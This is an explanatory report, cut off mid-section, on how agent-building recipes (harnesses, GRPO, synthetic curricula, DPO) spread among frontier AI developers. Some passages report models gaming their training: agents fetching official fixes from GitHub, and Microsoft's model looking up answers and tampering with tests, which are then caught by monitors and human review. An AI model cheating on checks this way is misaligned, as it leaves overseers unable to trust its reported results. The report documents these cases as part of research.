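# How methods for building frontier AI agents spread between developers, and whether they can be contained

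## What an agent-building recipe contains and how it can travel

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. For instance, an agent given a faulty program searches the code, edits files and runs tests until it fixes the fault or runs out of time or steps. A handful of companies build the most capable ("frontier") agents, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI in China.

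These rival companies learn a great deal from one another. Their researchers read the same papers, reuse the same public code and change employers, and Anthropic has accused several competitors of training on the outputs of its models. How fast methods spread by these routes affects how long any developer keeps a lead and how many others will soon match it. Some companies and governments would like to slow that spread, but whether they can depends first on what is spreading.

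### How developers make an agent

The work starts with pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and together they make up the trained model. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. All later training is called post-training. Some developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights and sell access through an API, an interface that receives requests from customers' programs.

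A model only produces text, and the harness is the software around it that turns that text into action. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) names four things a harness must have and describes what goes wrong without each. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot read or change files. Without context management, which selects the text that enters the model's limited window, old output crowds out useful information. Without control mechanisms such as step limits and independent checks, nobody can tell whether the model made the repairs it reports. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) divides the same software into seven parts and notes that one working harness, mini-SWE-agent, fits in roughly 100 lines of code.

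Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when it opens an empty file. A base model can only continue the text of the report, perhaps with a plausible repair or another bug report in the same style. Inside a harness, the model's reply can contain a command, such as a search for the function that opens files. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats, often dozens of times, until the model submits a patch (a set of changes to the code).

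Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, measured how much post-training adds to this arrangement. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from public Python projects. A repair counts only if the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and the tests that already passed still do. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 6.2% of the tasks in OpenHands, a popular harness. Song and colleagues first trained a version of the model on records of stronger models doing such repairs, which raised the figure to 57.8%. They then used reinforcement learning, having the model attempt repairs itself and rewarding the successful ones, and reached 61.4%. They ran their models in a lightly adapted version of OpenHands, but the change of harness is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. A score of 61.4% is no longer remarkable, since frontier systems solve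 about 99% of the 642 tasks in a newer benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026).

The evidence is less settled on how much the choice of harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of tasks in one harness and 34% in another. On the public SWE-bench leaderboard, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that a single model's scores typically spanned 15.6 percentage points across harnesses, slightly more than the 12.0 points across models within a single harness. But leaderboard entries come from different teams at different dates, and scores also vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models through three finished harnesses and repeated the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed about 13% of outcomes, roughly the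 same as rerunning the same harness. But one of the three, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows a similar pattern, with spreads across harnesses of 0.9 and 1.7 points for two models and 7.5 for a third, though the choice of harness could double the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) used per solved task.

The controlled runs deserve more weight for mature products. A badly matched harness can still make a good model perform poorly, but a competent harness is easy to obtain. For bug fixing, knowledge of how to train the model is probably harder to get.

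### The layers of a recipe

A recipe is the knowledge needed to reproduce a capability. Song and colleagues published nearly all of the recipe for their bug-fixing agent, so it is a convenient example to examine in detail.

The top layer is the idea that a model can improve by attempting real repairs and receiving a reward when the tests pass. It can be stated in one sentence, and a rival may infer it from a product announcement. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI development, describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success convinces others that the same result is possible and worth the effort.

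Below the idea is the algorithm. Song and colleagues used a variant of GRPO, which DeepSeek developed. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training strengthens those that did better than the rest of the group. In their version, if attempt *i* out of *G* earns reward *R*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (sum of the other attempts' rewards) / (*G* − 1).

If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1 and each failed attempt gets −1/3. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely and the steps in the failed attempts less likely.

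The training tasks and their graders are a separate layer of the recipe, and they take a lot of work to build. Song and colleagues drew on four public collections of software faults, which required about 13,000 container images, or sealed copies of a project with everything needed to run it. Stronger models attempted each task between 3 and 12 times. The team then dropped tasks that the models always or never solved, since those teach little. It also blocked two commands that display a project's history, because the history may contain the answer. Liu and Han found a similar problem when they left the web open in early test runs. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, in 71% of their attempts. Training a model in an environment where it can find the answer rewards it for looking the answer up.

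A recipe also includes settings and lessons from failed attempts. The settings are easy to publish, such as a learning rate of one millionth, 32 tasks per batch and at most 150 turns per attempt. The lessons are harder to convey. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of budget because the model kept writing and revising tests and never submitted a patch. These attempts received no reward, and training eventually collapsed. When the team checked the unsubmitted work, about 24% of it had fixed the fault. The team solved the problem by submitting unfinished patches automatically and giving half the reward to those that passed. Another team that knows this in advance can avoid a ruined run, but most reports leave such episodes out. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, says that published reports "only show what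 worked" and omit the debugging.

Infrastructure covers the systems that keep thousands of attempts running at once. Song and colleagues ran the containers on separate machines from the model and excluded any attempt whose container failed to start, so that a faulty disk would not count as a bad repair. Infrastructure also includes the harness, because training takes place inside it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points when run in another.

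Knowing a recipe is of little use without compute, the processing needed to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run.

### What each route can carry

| Route | What it usually carries | What usually stays behind |
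|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea, the algorithm, the main settings | Failed attempts, debugging, often the data |
| Code repository | The exact algorithm, final settings and training software; tasks and graders if the team releases them | The reasons for each choice, and the hardware |
| Leaked file | An exact copy of whatever the file contains | Everything outside the file |
| Hired engineer | Judgement about every layer, including what failed | The former employer's data, code and machines |
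| Rival model's outputs | Worked examples of the capability | The method that produced it |

A code repository can convey much more of a recipe than a paper does. *DAPO* (2025), a project of the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1. The team applied plain GRPO to the same base model that DeepSeek had used in one experiment, and scored 30 on AIME, an American mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had scored 47. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and the team suspected that the R1 paper omitted important details. It closed the gap with its own techniques, which raised the score from 30 to 50 in five steps. This result doesn't show whether DeepSeek used the same techniques. The team then released its code, data and settings together, so other groups did not have to work out the missing details themselves.

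A leaked file gives exact information about only part of a recipe. Barbaste and colleagues could study Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, because a copy of its source was in circulation. A competitor can learn from such a copy how Anthropic defined 43 tools, but not how it trained the model that calls them. An engineer who changes employer brings little exact text but a good deal of tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have not written down. Training one model on another's outputs, which developers call distillation, can transfer an ability while revealing almost nothing about how the first developer produced it.

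Epoch AI adds gossip between researchers to the list of ways methods spread, and notes that methods also reach the richest laboratories, which read the academic literature and can copy open models as easily as anyone. It also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would have less need to experiment if complete recipes were reaching them.

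### Four kinds of spread

People often say that AI "diffuses" without specifying whether they mean methods, models, abilities or customers. These can move separately.

All or part of a recipe can spread without any model weights. One of the *DAPO* techniques, "clip-higher", raises the cap on how much a single training update may increase a token's probability. With the usual cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, so the model settles early on familiar choices and stops exploring. *DAPO* raises the cap to 28%. Two other teams used clip-higher without needing the *DAPO* model's weights. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the electronics company Xiaomi adopted it for its MiMo-7B model, and Song and colleagues later used it for bug fixing.

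Weights can also spread without the recipe. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, for example, but researchers who had both the weights and the paper struggled to reproduce the training.

The bug-fixing agent is also an example of a capability that moved without its original recipe. Song and colleagues recorded repairs by two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 from MiniMax and GLM-4.6 from Zhipu AI. The records transferred much of the skill to a different model, and the team did not need to know how either company had trained its model.

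The use of a finished agent spreads most easily. Liu and Han, at Shandong University, ran Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API, and it solved 36 to 38 of their 45 hardest tasks. They received the repairs but not the weights or the training method. The number of customers is therefore poor evidence of how many developers could build such a system.

### Copying and independent discovery

When two developers arrive at the same method, one may have learned it from the other, or both may have found it independently. Developers start from the same literature, face the same engineering problems and try to raise scores on the same benchmarks, so independent discovery is more likely than it looks. Timing alone rarely shows which happened. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, one trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers, and several laboratories followed within months.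 The Epoch AI essay reports, from word of mouth, that Anthropic reimplemented the approach about two weeks after the announcement. If this is true, the idea alone may have been enough for a capable team to work from, or Anthropic may have already done much of the work.

Arbitrary details are better evidence of copying, because engineering needs do not dictate them. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that none searches code using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. All of them use plainer methods such as text search, a choice eleven teams could easily have made separately. But the study also found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had adopted word for word the vocabulary that Claude Code uses for hooks, the points where users can insert their own commands. Independent discovery does not produce identical names. Codex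 had also gained a tool for importing Claude Code sessions.

An acknowledgement in a paper is stronger evidence still. Song and colleagues, for example, state that they adopt clip-higher. A documented opportunity to copy, such as a leak or a change of employer before the resemblance appeared, also strengthens the case. Resemblance between models' outputs is weaker evidence than it seems. Analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and one such comparison might suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much to make of this, since there are also suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

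Many recipes spread by more than one route. Another developer may take the idea from an announcement and an algorithm from a paper, then rediscover the settings by experiment.

Evidence on how agent recipes spread comes from published training methods, the source code of harnesses, leaked files, outsiders' reconstructions, the movement of staff, and models trained on a rival's outputs. Release dates and test scores provide estimates of the lag between the first model to reach a level of capability and a later developer's model that matches it. Other studies try to separate the contribution of secret methods from that of compute. There is also a record of what happened when companies and governments tried containment, meaning any measure to stop or delay a recipe reaching other developers.

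## Published training methods: synthetic curricula and preference alignment

The spread of methods is easiest to trace through papers and technical reports, because they have dates and cite the work they build on. Two training methods show how much developers can learn from these publications. A synthetic curriculum is a series of machine-generated training tasks whose difficulty the developer keeps close to the limit of what the model can do. Iterative preference alignment means sampling answers from a model, ranking them, training the model towards the preferred ones and repeating the process. Researchers had published the core of both methods before 2025. Since then, developers have disclosed far more about curricula for agents and incorporated much of preference alignment into reinforcement learning.

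### How a synthetic curriculum works

A synthetic curriculum needs a proposer to write tasks, a checker to grade attempts and a filter to discard tasks that are too easy or too hard. DeepSeek described a clear example in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a model released that December.

DeepSeek's proposer is itself an agent. It receives a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with a command line and a search tool. The agent collects relevant data from the internet and stores it in a database. It then writes tools for querying the data, such as a function that lists all the hotels in a city. Next it writes a simple task and two short programs, one that solves the task and one that verifies the solution. The solving program may call the tools but may not read the database directly, which guarantees that the task can be solved with the tools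 alone. If the solution fails verification, the agent revises one program or the other until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder, updates both programs and adds tools if the existing ones are no longer enough.

One of the resulting tasks asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan together and have at least 4.0 stars each, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. A model has to search through many combinations to find a valid plan, but a short program can check a finished plan almost instantly. DeepSeek looked for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, because a developer with the checking program can grade any number of attempts without paying a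 person to read them.

The weak point is that one agent writes both the task and its checker. Even when the two programs agree, they may both be based on the same misreading of the task, which training would then reward.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach the most

The need for a filter follows from the arithmetic of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind the bug-fixing agent described earlier, which scores each attempt against others at the same task. In the form that DeepSeek uses, the advantage is

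*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_G).

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a fraction *p* of the attempts succeed. Each success then has an advantage of 1 − *p* and each failure has −*p*. The average squared advantage, which indicates how strongly the group pushes the model, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

This is also the variance of the reward. It peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50% and falls to 0.09 at 90%. If the model always succeeds or always fails, every advantage is zero, and the developer has paid for attempts from which the model learns nothing.

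Some developers also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes a version of GRPO that does this. The division makes the average squared advantage the same at every success rate except 0% and 100%, where the group still gives no training signal. At a 90% success rate, each success gets an advantage of only about +0.33 and each failure gets −3, so the few failures dominate the update.

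Microsoft therefore filters tasks twice. The model first makes 16 attempts at each task, and the system drops the task unless between 1 and 12 of them succeed (a success rate of 5% to 80%). Surviving tasks get 128 attempts, and training uses only those with a success rate between 10% and 80%. A task that the model always solves thus uses 16 attempts instead of 128 or more. This matters because generating attempts takes up most of the hardware. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips only generated attempts. Since the current model makes the attempts, the selection also changes during training. A task that the model solves 5% of the time may be too hard now, useful later in training, and eventually too easy.

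DeepSeek used a looser filter for its synthetic tool-use tasks, keeping any task the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task with a true success rate of 1% would pass about 63% of the time. The filter removes tasks that are impossible or have a broken checker, but it does not remove easy ones. DeepSeek relied on its proposer to make the tasks hard enough, and a spot check of 50 randomly chosen tasks suggests that it did. An earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time on them, and the best closed model succeeded 62% of the time.

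### From Minecraft to general tool use

The idea of letting a model set its own tasks predates these systems. In 2023 a team from Nvidia and several universities published Voyager, an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed goals that suited the agent's surroundings and possessions, wrote code to reach them and checked the results. Voyager saved working code in a library for later use. The curriculum guided only the agent's exploration, and the team did not change GPT-4's weights.

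WebRL, which researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI published in 2024, used a curriculum to train the model itself to work on websites. The system wrote new tasks based on those the agent had failed, and a separately trained model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Absolute Zero (2025) used a single model to both write and solve programming puzzles, with a Python interpreter checking the answers. The model got no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solved. Otherwise the reward was 1 minus its success rate, so it was highest for puzzles the model rarely solved.

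In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which it had trained using task synthesis for tool use on a much larger scale. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. It also had models write more than 20,000 synthetic tools, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and branching into specific applications. From these it assembled thousands of simulated agents with different instructions and sets of tools. Each agent received tasks with a rubric listing the criteria for success. Language models played the users, a simulator imitated the tools' responses, and another model judged the results. Moonshot kept only the records of successful attempts, which gave it tens of thousands of training examples, and trained K2 to imitate them. The Kimi team credits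 ACEBench, a test of tool use, with inspiring the pipeline.

Moonshot acknowledged that a simulated tool can return an answer no real tool would give. For programming tasks, it ran the code in real sandboxes, and its infrastructure could keep more than 10,000 of them open at once.

Five months later, DeepSeek's approach relied less on simulation. Its synthetic tools were working functions that queried a real database, and the model was trained on them with reinforcement learning. For programming, DeepSeek took millions of bug reports from GitHub and the pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed the bugs. An agent built a runnable copy of each project, which DeepSeek accepted only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had already passed. For web search, one agent wrote questions about obscure subjects, several others tried to answer them, and another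 agent with search tools checked the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only when the reference answer was correct and every other answer was demonstrably wrong.

Microsoft AI reports that it started a similar process with 102 million public pull requests, of which about 4.87 million met its basic requirements and had a linked bug report. An agent managed to build a working environment for 2.08 million of these. Useful tests remained for 745,452, and 265,617 passed the final checks and became training tasks, about 5.5% of the 4.87 million candidates. Many of the failed candidates still had a working environment, so Microsoft wrote new problems and tests for some of them. For general tool use, a separate pipeline took plain-English descriptions of a business setting, such as inventory management, and generated the database, tools, tasks and checks.

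| System | Tools | Environments | Tasks or examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025), tool use | Over 3,000 real and over 20,000 synthetic | Mostly simulated | Tens of thousands of examples |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), general tool use | Written for each environment | 1,827 synthetic | 4,417 tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, other agent work | Real search, coding and notebook tools | Real | 50,275 search, 24,667 coding and 5,908 code-interpreter tasks |
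| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026), general tool use | Often over 50 per environment | Over 150 synthetic | 130,000 tasks |
| MAI-Thinking-1, coding | A command line and a text editor | 265,617, from 94,044 projects | One task per environment |

These counts measure different things, since DeepSeek's synthetic environments have about 2.4 tasks each and Microsoft's have more than 800. Neither figure shows how varied the tasks are or how much each one taught the model. The reports are more useful for showing that several companies have made the procedure work than for ranking their curricula.

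Developers outside the largest laboratories have also released such data and recipes, so no single developer could now withdraw the method by ceasing to publish. *TOUCAN* (2025) provides 1.5 million examples of tool use generated from real MCP environments. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent whose training data came from a fully automatic pipeline, without costly human annotation. Alibaba also released the model and framework. In May 2026 a group at Ohio State University released *QUEST* (2026), an open recipe for research agents trained on fully synthetic tasks. The group found that its 35-billion-parameter model approached or beat some closed agents on eight benchmarks. By October, *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) cited several other projects from the same year that generate tasks or environments for agents,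 including EnvScaler, ScaleEnv and FACET.

Using a published training method well is still expensive. DeepSeek's spending on post-training was more than 10% of its spending on pre-training, and the company attributes its model's gains partly to that investment.

### Preference alignment, one pair at a time

No short program can check whether an answer is tactful or whether an explanation suits its reader. For qualities like these, developers collect comparisons between answers. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

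In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published a simpler alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO). It trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. For one prompt with a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(*w*) / π_ref(*w*) ) − ln( π(*l*) / π_ref(*l*) ) ] ).

Here π(*w*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, and π_ref(*w*) is the probability that a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, gives to it. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the reference, and smaller values let it move further away.

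Suppose β is 0.1 and the two log-ratios are +2 and −3. The model has become about 7 times as likely as the reference to give the preferred answer, and about one-twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. Multiplying the difference of 5 by β gives a margin of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. Before training, when the model and the reference are identical, the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. As the margin grows, the loss flattens and the pair has less effect on training.

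The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If they were −1 and −6, the loss would still be 0.47, although the model would now be less likely to give either answer. DPO can therefore teach a model which of two answers is better without making the better one more likely.

Developers can apply DPO once to a fixed collection of pairs. The iterative version repeats the following steps:

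1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have people, a reward model or the model itself rank the answers, and pair a high-ranked answer with a low-ranked one.
3. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.
4. Freeze a copy of the improved model as the new reference, and start again.

Fresh samples matter because the old pairs contain mistakes that the model may no longer make. Resetting the reference to the current model returns both log-ratios to zero and lets the model keep changing. But training then no longer keeps the model close to the original, so a bias in the rankings can build up from round to round.

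Two publications from 2024 brought this loop close to production use. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, researchers at Meta and New York University had a model grade its own answers and trained it on the resulting pairs over successive rounds. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models described six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new human preferences, used a reward model to select good answers, trained on those answers, and applied DPO. Competitors could now read how a large company used the method in a finished model.

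### What checkable rewards replaced

Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, names reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, together with GRPO, as the main focus of language model development that year. Developers shifted to this approach after OpenAI's o1, which rivals raced to reproduce, and DeepSeek's publication of the R1 paper in January 2025. Raschka points out that earlier post-training methods depended on expensive written answers or preference labels. An answer key or a set of software tests can grade far more attempts cheaply.

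If two repairs both fail, a test rejects both, but a human judge can still prefer the tidier one, and DPO will train the model towards it. For mathematics, programming and much tool use, checkable rewards have therefore replaced rankings as the main training signal.

Preferences still shape the rest of the model's behaviour, but the large developers now use them in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a single stage that trains reasoning, agent skills and alignment with human preferences. DeepSeek grades reasoning and agent tasks with rules, and general requests with a reward model that has a separate rubric for each prompt. It merged the stages because training a model in one stage after another can make it forget what it learned earlier.

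Moonshot kept a form of self-grading in Kimi K2. The model compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and the results serve as rewards. Because a self-grading model could reinforce its own preferences, Moonshot continually updated the grader with results from tasks that have checkable answers, on the theory that getting better at grading those tasks would also make it better at grading subjective ones.

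Microsoft AI trained a reward model entirely on human preferences, but found that it could not simply add that model's score to the others. In an audit of answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy, the reward model still gave 87.8% of them at least 3 points out of 5, so a well-written harmful answer could get a good total score. Microsoft therefore gives any answer that its safety judge rejects the lowest possible reward, regardless of its other scores. For some other prompts, a less important grader's score counts only when all the attempts in a group tie on the more important one.

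### What Microsoft disclosed and left out

*MAI-Thinking-1* is one of the more detailed recent disclosures, and it covers every layer of the recipe.

| Layer | What the report discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Types of source, cut-off dates, 30 trillion tokens of main pre-training, and each step in building the coding tasks | The full list of datasets and the names of data providers |
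| Graders | Software tests, database checks, AI judges and the order of priority among them | Some exact values, such as the rewards for honest and dishonest answers |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, attempts per task, filter limits and clipping limits | Some thresholds, such as those for removing near-duplicate reasoning problems |
| Failures | Collapsed runs, three kinds of cheating and a misleading data experiment | Details of most alternatives that performed worse |

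The company gives privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons for withholding the list of datasets. A rival with only the document would also have to rebuild the 265,617 coding environments, though it would know the steps and roughly how many candidates to expect to lose.

The settings are precise enough to copy. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate of one millionth, reduced slightly for the longest answers. The maximum answer length started at 8,000 tokens and doubled in stages to 128,000, because the model rarely benefits from long reasoning early in training. Microsoft also modified *DAPO*'s clip-higher, replacing the fixed cap with one that moves with entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. The cap loosens when entropy falls below a target of 0.3 and tightens when it rises above that target.

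Microsoft AI also describes several failures that would be expensive to discover independently. Some early training runs collapsed because the software that generated attempts and the software that updated the weights calculated slightly different probabilities. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse often did not help, because the damage had begun many steps earlier. The team instead took about a million successful reasoning records from the run, trained a fresh copy of the model on them and continued from there. Records from several late checkpoints worked better than records from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied.

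The model also cheated on coding tasks by looking up the official fix online or in the project's history, and by tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access and deleted every later change from the history, but left the earlier history for legitimate use. It also hid the tests until grading and restored any test files the model had altered. Some kinds of tampering are still difficult to block, so other models monitor the attempts and people review the suspicious ones.

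The most expensive lesson in Microsoft's report concerned pre-training data. Microsoft compared a mixture rich in science and mathematics with one rich in code. In small experiments, the science-heavy mixture did better on science material, as expected. The team then trained a much larger model on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens per model, and the code-heavy mixture overtook the other midway through training. The team suspects the cause was two repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. These sources may have helped a small model but offered too little variety for a large one. Other developers can learn from the report, without training two large models themselves, that small experiments can lead them to choose the wrong data.

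Microsoft says its training data for the model included no outputs from other companies' models. The model solved 73.5% of SWE-bench Verified, close to DeepSeek-V3.2's 73.1% but below the 80.8% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company with enough compute can evidently reach this level without distillation. The result doesn't show that published papers were enough, because Microsoft also had its own researchers' experience and 8,000 advanced chips for pre-training.

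### Why developers publish

Publishing a training method helps competitors, so developers must expect something in return. Microsoft says it hopes to encourage a transparent and scientific approach to AI development. This reason may be sincere, but a company would probably give the same one if it mainly wanted to attract researchers and customers.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) studied the motives of Chinese developers more closely. Open releases earn researchers credibility abroad, create a community that improves the models, and can bring in customers for paid services such as Alibaba's cloud computing. Once some companies release good models openly, others face pressure to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had strongly defended closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. The Chinese government also supports open technology, although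 DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state help.

Most of these reasons explain why a company would release weights, which it could do without explaining how it made them. Meinhardt and colleagues note that few developers share their training data along with their pre-training and post-training code. The desire for credibility among researchers best explains why a company would publish a detailed report, since other researchers can judge a method only if they can read it.

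A developer that trails the leaders also has less to lose by publishing. Its rivals at the front may already know most of what it publishes, while the report can still improve its reputation. This is an inference from who publishes, not a reason the companies give, but it fits the evidence. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, and Microsoft's model trailed several others in the company's own comparison. Detailed reports therefore reveal more about how to come close to the frontier than about what the leaders do. Some laboratories have also decided to withhold papers altogether.

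Developers that publish their methods usually do so within days or weeks of releasing the model, so competitors don't wait long to read them. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek's technical report on R1 appeared two days after the model. Zhipu AI took about a week and a half for GLM-4.5, Alibaba took two weeks for Qwen3, and Moonshot took two and a half weeks for Kimi K2.

The practice has continued in 2026. Moonshot's Hugging Face model card for the much larger successor, *Kimi K3*, offers a full report alongside the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 discussion with Florian Brand, Lambert says that President Xi Jinping had just committed China to openness as a strategy. However, Meinhardt and colleagues warn that a serious incident or security threat could lead the Chinese government to restrict open models.

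The reports could also come to cover less of the recipe. Lambert and Brand have heard that Chinese laboratories are beginning to buy training data and environments from outside companies, though nobody outside the laboratories knows how much. A report can describe a purchased environment in a sentence, without enough detail for a reader to recreate it. But suppliers can sell the same environments to several developers, and Brand expects later buyers may get them at a discount. If so, part of the recipe would spread through these sales even if nobody publishes it.

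### What citations can prove

Authors cite earlier work for many reasons, so most citations are weak evidence that they adopted a method. *TOUCAN*'s citation of the Kimi K2 report, for instance, shows that its authors knew of K2, but not that they borrowed Moonshot's pipeline.

*MAI-Thinking-1* contains stronger evidence, because in it Microsoft, an American company, explicitly credits a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, for published methods it adopted. When Microsoft's model generates an attempt, it chooses each token only from the most likely candidates, which together account for 97% of the probability. If the training step then considers all possible tokens, its probabilities no longer match those used to generate the attempt, and Microsoft found that a run could diverge within a few steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a remedy, which is to save the list of permitted tokens and apply the same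 list during training. Microsoft uses this remedy and states that it follows DeepSeek. It also used a prompt from DeepSeek's R1 paper to get its model to start reasoning, and reprints the prompt with credit.

Similarities between methods are harder to interpret without such statements. For example, DeepSeek and Microsoft check known fixes in the same way, but this need not mean that one copied the other. SWE-bench had already established the method, and Microsoft names a different project, SWE-rebench, as the inspiration for its pipeline. Moonshot selected reasoning problems of moderate difficulty for Kimi K2, and Microsoft later did the same, but each could have derived this filter from the arithmetic of group-based training.

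Citations can also give a misleading date. Raschka credits GRPO to the R1 paper of January 2025, but DeepSeek and Microsoft both cite a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. Counting from R1 would make the algorithm appear to have spread faster than it did. Publication alone was apparently not enough to make it popular, since Raschka describes a surge of research in 2025, after R1 had shown what the algorithm could do in a strong model.

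Adoption also does not prove that a technique improves results. Showing that requires comparing training with and without it. Raschka tried several of the published changes to GRPO in his own training runs and found that bad updates no longer ruined them, so he no longer had to return to saved checkpoints. This is useful independent support, though his runs were far smaller than a frontier laboratory's.

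Developers who publish little are mostly missing from the citation record. Citations cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic adopted synthetic curricula from these papers, developed them earlier or uses something better. Companies that publish release their reports only after training has finished, so the citations give the latest date by which a developer knew of a method. The developer may have been using it for months by then.

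## Tool use and memory traced through the source code of coding agents

Outsiders learn about a developer's training methods only if someone writes about them. Harnesses are easier to study because many companies publish the code along with a dated record of every change. Researchers can use these to see where companies solved a problem the same way, and sometimes who copied whom. Many of the features that have spread give the model either tools or a memory that outlasts its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

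### How a harness gives a model tools

The basic design dates from 2022, when researchers at Princeton University and Google published ReAct. They prompted a language model to alternate between reasoning in words and taking actions, such as searching Wikipedia. They added the result of each action to the prompt so that the model could revise its plan. Barbaste and colleagues found variations of this loop in all eleven harnesses they studied.

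The model retains nothing between steps. The harness therefore resends the whole conversation with every call, including the instructions, the model's earlier reasoning and the output of every tool, as Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*.

The harness includes a definition of each available tool in the model's prompt, with the tool's name, a description and the arguments it accepts. A file-reading tool, for example, might require a path and accept an optional starting line. When the model names a tool and fills in the arguments, the harness checks the request, gets the user's permission if necessary and runs the tool. Some harnesses also have a plan mode, which blocks every tool that changes something until the user approves the model's plan.

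Tool definitions take up space in every prompt, whether or not the model uses the tools. Claude Code therefore loads only a core set of its 43 tools at the start, along with a tool for finding the rest. When the model needs a less common tool, it searches by keyword and the harness adds the matching definition. Barbaste and colleagues call this deferred tool loading and estimate that it shortens the initial prompt by about 40%. Codex does the same with a search that ranks the results. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, defers the definitions of add-on tools only when they would fill more than a tenth of the context window.

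### What happens when a task outgrows the context window

The simplest harnesses do nothing to shorten a long conversation. In mini-SWE-agent, the history grows until it no longer fits in the model's context window, and the attempt ends. Seven of the eleven harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation as it nears the limit and continues from the summary.

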